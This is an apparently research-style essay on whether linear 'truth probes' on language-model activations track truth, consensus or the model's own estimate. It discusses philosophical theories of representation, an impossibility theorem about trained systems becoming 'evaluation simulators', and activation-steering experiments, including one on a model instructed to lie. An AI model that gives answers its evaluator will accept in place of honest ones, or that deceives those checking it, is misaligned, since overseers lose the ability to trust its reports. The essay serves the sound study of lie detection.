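A probe may track the model's own best estimate instead of the truth, though that estimate is what a lie detector should track. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explain the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen wrongly report an offside, a referee who repeats their call is honest but not truthful. Similarly, a probe on a model with misleading training data can at most report the model's estimate.

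To tell the model's estimate of truth from truth itself, a researcher needs cases where the model is confidently wrong. Cases where a probe is more accurate than the model's answers are not enough, as *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) showed with two older models. On a set of claims written by crowdworkers, GPT-J answered 50.4% correctly when asked directly, while a probe on its activations got 71.0%. That gap is not clear evidence of hidden knowledge, because the probe had been trained on labelled examples and the model had seen none. Across the paper's three datasets, most disagreements occurred where either the probe or the model was unsure. Confident contradictions were common on only one dataset, and there the probe was often wrong.

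It is also useful to include statements whose truth nobody can determine, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". A probe that tracks the model's estimate should be undecided about this sentence, so a confident score would suggest that the probe tracks something else.

### A better-informed judge at every step

Testing a probe on popular misconceptions can rule out that it tracks lay opinion, but it could still be tracking what a layperson would believe after looking things up. Reversed medical practices can rule out the opinion of experts at the time, but not that of present-day experts. Results that nobody yet knows can rule out all existing opinion, but the probe could still be tracking what an expert would conclude after years of thinking through the available evidence. No such expert has to exist, because the model could encode what that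 person would conclude.

No dataset can end this sequence by itself, because each label has to come from some way of checking the claim, such as a reference work, a clinical trial or a calculation. The labels therefore match "what a person who had checked this would conclude" exactly as well as they match truth.

However, the later judges are hard to separate from the facts. If an experiment's result appears in no training text, the model has to estimate the result before it can encode what a reader of that result would conclude, and simulating the reader adds nothing to the estimate. So the sequence effectively ends with a judge who has the same information as the model and uses it equally well, and whose opinion is therefore the model's own best estimate.

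The distinction between the truth and a simulated judge's opinion matters in practice when the judge has less information than the model. A good enough judge with all of the model's information would be right wherever anyone needs an answer. But in the vault example, the human simulator gives the answer of someone who sees only the hacked video, and a cleverer viewer would have no more information.

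Friedl and colleagues prove that a system's honest answers are always true only if the system is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. The same condition applies to a simulated judge. Greater intelligence helps with the first requirement but not the second, and people most want a truth probe when a human judge's observations would not determine the answer.

Ordinary testing is also bad at finding rare differences. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of the statements in some population, and a researcher draws 300 of them at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the judge's mistakes is

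0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Even 300 statements with no disagreements would barely rule out a 1% error rate. They would provide no evidence about other kinds of statements, such as those about a vault with a hacked camera. A better approach is to look for statements where the judge lacks specific information that the model has.

### The disjunction problem

Philosophers faced the same ambiguity when they asked what makes a brain state *about* one thing rather than another. In Fred Dretske's 1981 account, a state carries the information that something is the case if this is certain given the state and what the receiver already knows. If a probe's high scores occur only with statements that are both true and believed, then a high score carries the information that a statement is true and also that it is believed, and the correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the score represents.

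The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a version of this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies it to machine learning. Suppose horses trigger a certain brain state, and so do cows on dark nights. If a state means whatever reliably triggers it, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night" and is never wrong, even though we would naturally say that it means "horse" and that the cows cause errors.

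Dretske proposed that a learning period fixes what the state means. While a teacher corrects the learner, only horses trigger the state, so later responses to cows are mistakes. Fodor objected that a cow seen on a dark night during the learning period would have triggered the state too. A probe's training set corresponds to this learning period. The probe might have scored "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania" highly from the start, but the training set contained no popular errors that would have revealed this.

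Disjunctions are not just a philosopher's invention here, because a linear probe can easily compute one. Let *t* be 1 for true statements and *c* be 1 for believed ones, with 0 otherwise. Then

- *t* + *c* > 0.5 means "true or believed"
- *t* + *c* > 1.5 means "true and believed".

The two rules have the same weights and differ only in the cut-off. Both are perfect on statements where truth and consensus agree, but the first misclassifies believed falsehoods and the second misclassifies disbelieved truths. The second rule would therefore get a perfect score on a test that compares popular myths with ordinary facts. This is another reason to include both believed falsehoods and disbelieved truths, and to report the accuracy for each.

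Fodor's own solution is called asymmetric dependence. Cows trigger the "horse" state only because horses do, so the state means "horse". If horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too, but horses would still trigger it if cows stopped.

A probe's score can therefore respond to consensus and still mean truth, if it responds only because consensus is evidence of truth, as it can be in the survey prompts. The score means consensus if it responds to truth only because true statements are usually believed.

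To find out which, a builder needs statements where belief is not evidence of truth. The builder could write one prompt in which 80% of people who had checked the records believed a claim, and another in which 80% of people who had read a fabricated report believed it. A score that tracks consensus should rise in both cases, while one that tracks truth should rise only in the first. This only approximates Fodor's condition, which concerns what would happen if the links themselves were broken, whereas a prompt leaves them in place.

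Another family of theories, going back to Ruth Millikan, ties meaning to function instead of causes. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out, language models are not products of biological evolution, so their states would have to get their functions from training. Encoding the errors that writers share helps a model predict text, so the function of a "truth direction" might be to mark what writers accept rather than what is true. Later training that rewards correct mathematics or working code could give the same direction a different function.

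### The impossibility result

Friedl and colleagues prove a formal version of the worry about human simulators. Their result concerns AI systems that people train to answer questions, and it rests on several assumptions:

- The system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them.
- The system makes no mistakes about what it observes directly.
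- An honest answer is the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable.
- Rewards during training can depend only on what the developers observe.
- Training is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally under the training conditions.

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the system can learn, every system that performs optimally is what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator will consider correct. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because a system that can't predict them may still do best by being honest.

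Training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. For example, an engineer might label every piece of code correctly during training but miss subtle faults in code that someone later writes to deceive reviewers. "Is the code correct?" and "Would the engineer call it correct?" have the same answers throughout training.

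This is the aliasing argument applied to trained systems instead of probes. The theorem shows that training *may* produce the simulator, not that it usually will. Real training methods are also biased towards some equally good solutions over others, and those biases might favour honesty.

The theorem doesn't rule out truth probes, because it covers training that depends only on behaviour, whereas a probe uses activations. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability methods to future work. Probes have two advantages over a trained reporter. Fitting a probe doesn't change the model, so the model can't learn to satisfy the evaluator. A linear probe is also too simple to simulate the evaluator by itself. Developers would lose the first advantage if they trained the model to score well on the probe, because that could change its activations.

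The difficulty with labels still applies, because a researcher can test a probe only on statements that somebody has checked. The researcher needs some other reason to trust the probe on the rest.

### Moving activations along a truth direction

A probe may pass these tests because the model uses the direction that the probe found. Decoding doesn't establish this, since a probe can pick up information that has no effect on the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require a belief-like representation to influence what the model writes in the way a belief would. Researchers test for this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and observing the effect on the output.

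In the experiment by Marks and Tegmark on Spanish translations, the effect depended heavily on how they had found the direction. The table uses the same scale as before, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete reversal), and adds the change from true to false:

| Direction | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
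| Plain and negated cities, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Plain and negated cities, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two probes trained on cities were about equally accurate on these translations, but in the smaller model the mass-mean direction had roughly twice the effect. The likelihood direction works well for making false statements look true, but in the larger model it is much weaker than the truth directions at making true statements look false. Researchers should therefore test both changes, because testing only the first would make the likelihood direction look almost as good as the truth directions.

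These experiments also need controls, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compared a probe's direction with directions perpendicular to it. The probe's direction flipped more answers, but the others had a noticeable effect too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead measure how much more the change affects the probability of the correct answer than the probability of random words.

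*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) avoids unnaturally large changes by copying a value from one sentence to another. If *v* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

*h*_new = *h*_base + (*v* · *h*_source − *v* · *h*_base) *v*.

The experiment uses people's birth years. If *v* is the direction the model uses, copying the value along *v* from someone born in the 1980s to someone born in the 1920s should move the model's answer towards the 1980s. The paper concludes that fitting probes without regularisation tends to produce directions that fail this test.

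The most accurate probe doesn't always shift a model furthest toward the right answer. Ying and colleagues found a direction that classified many kinds of truth and lying well, and narrower ones that each worked for only one kind. They tested these on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 factual questions. On average, the narrow directions raised the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05, while the general one lowered it by 0.07. These are small changes, about 5% and 7% in the ratio itself. The effects nearly vanished on questions where the model had favoured the wrong answer, so the directions mostly changed its confidence and corrected few mistakes.

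Jayabahu found a similar mismatch in the game with allies and rivals. One model had only been instructed to lie to rivals. Jayabahu shifted its activations by various amounts along a probe's direction and recorded how often it truthfully told rivals that a secret bit was 1. The share ranged from 37% to 52% with the probe trained on both groups, which was the better truth detector, and from 16% to 93% with the probe trained only on allies. A researcher who chose the direction with the larger effect would have picked the worse truth probe. With the direction from the probe trained on both groups, the model never told rivals the truth when the bit was 0, so the shifts may also have pushed it towards answering "1" regardless of the truth.

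Schouten and colleagues tested inferences instead of true-or-false labels. Their prompts state a premise, such as that December falls in New York's winter, and then a conclusion that depends on it. When they moved the premise's activations towards "false" in a 13-billion-parameter model, the probe assigned a lower probability to conclusions that followed from the premise, by up to about ten percentage points, and a higher probability to conclusions that contradicted it. General disruption probably wouldn't produce opposite changes, so this is good evidence that the direction plays some part in inference.

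But the same probes responded to text that should make no difference. In a related seven-billion-parameter model, Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated premise. They then divided the shift in the conclusion's probability by the shift caused by the relevant premise. For a logistic regression probe trained without premises, the ratios averaged 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises, although the probe was 93% accurate. Training with premises lowered the ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. A difference in a probe's output between two statements may therefore come from the text before them. A dataset should use the same preceding text in every cell and include a version with irrelevant text as a baseline.

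None of these causal tests separates truth from consensus. Someone who accepts a premise usually accepts what follows from it, so moving activations along a consensus direction could change inferences in the same way as moving them along a truth direction. A better test would give the model two questions, one that depends on the truth and one that depends on opinion. After the sentence "Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania", for example, the questions could be which city to visit to see the state legislature and which city most quiz contestants would name as the capital. Moving the sentence towards "false" along a truth direction should mainly change the first answer, while a consensus direction should mainly change the second. Some change in both would be normal, because people are more likely to believe a claim if it is true.
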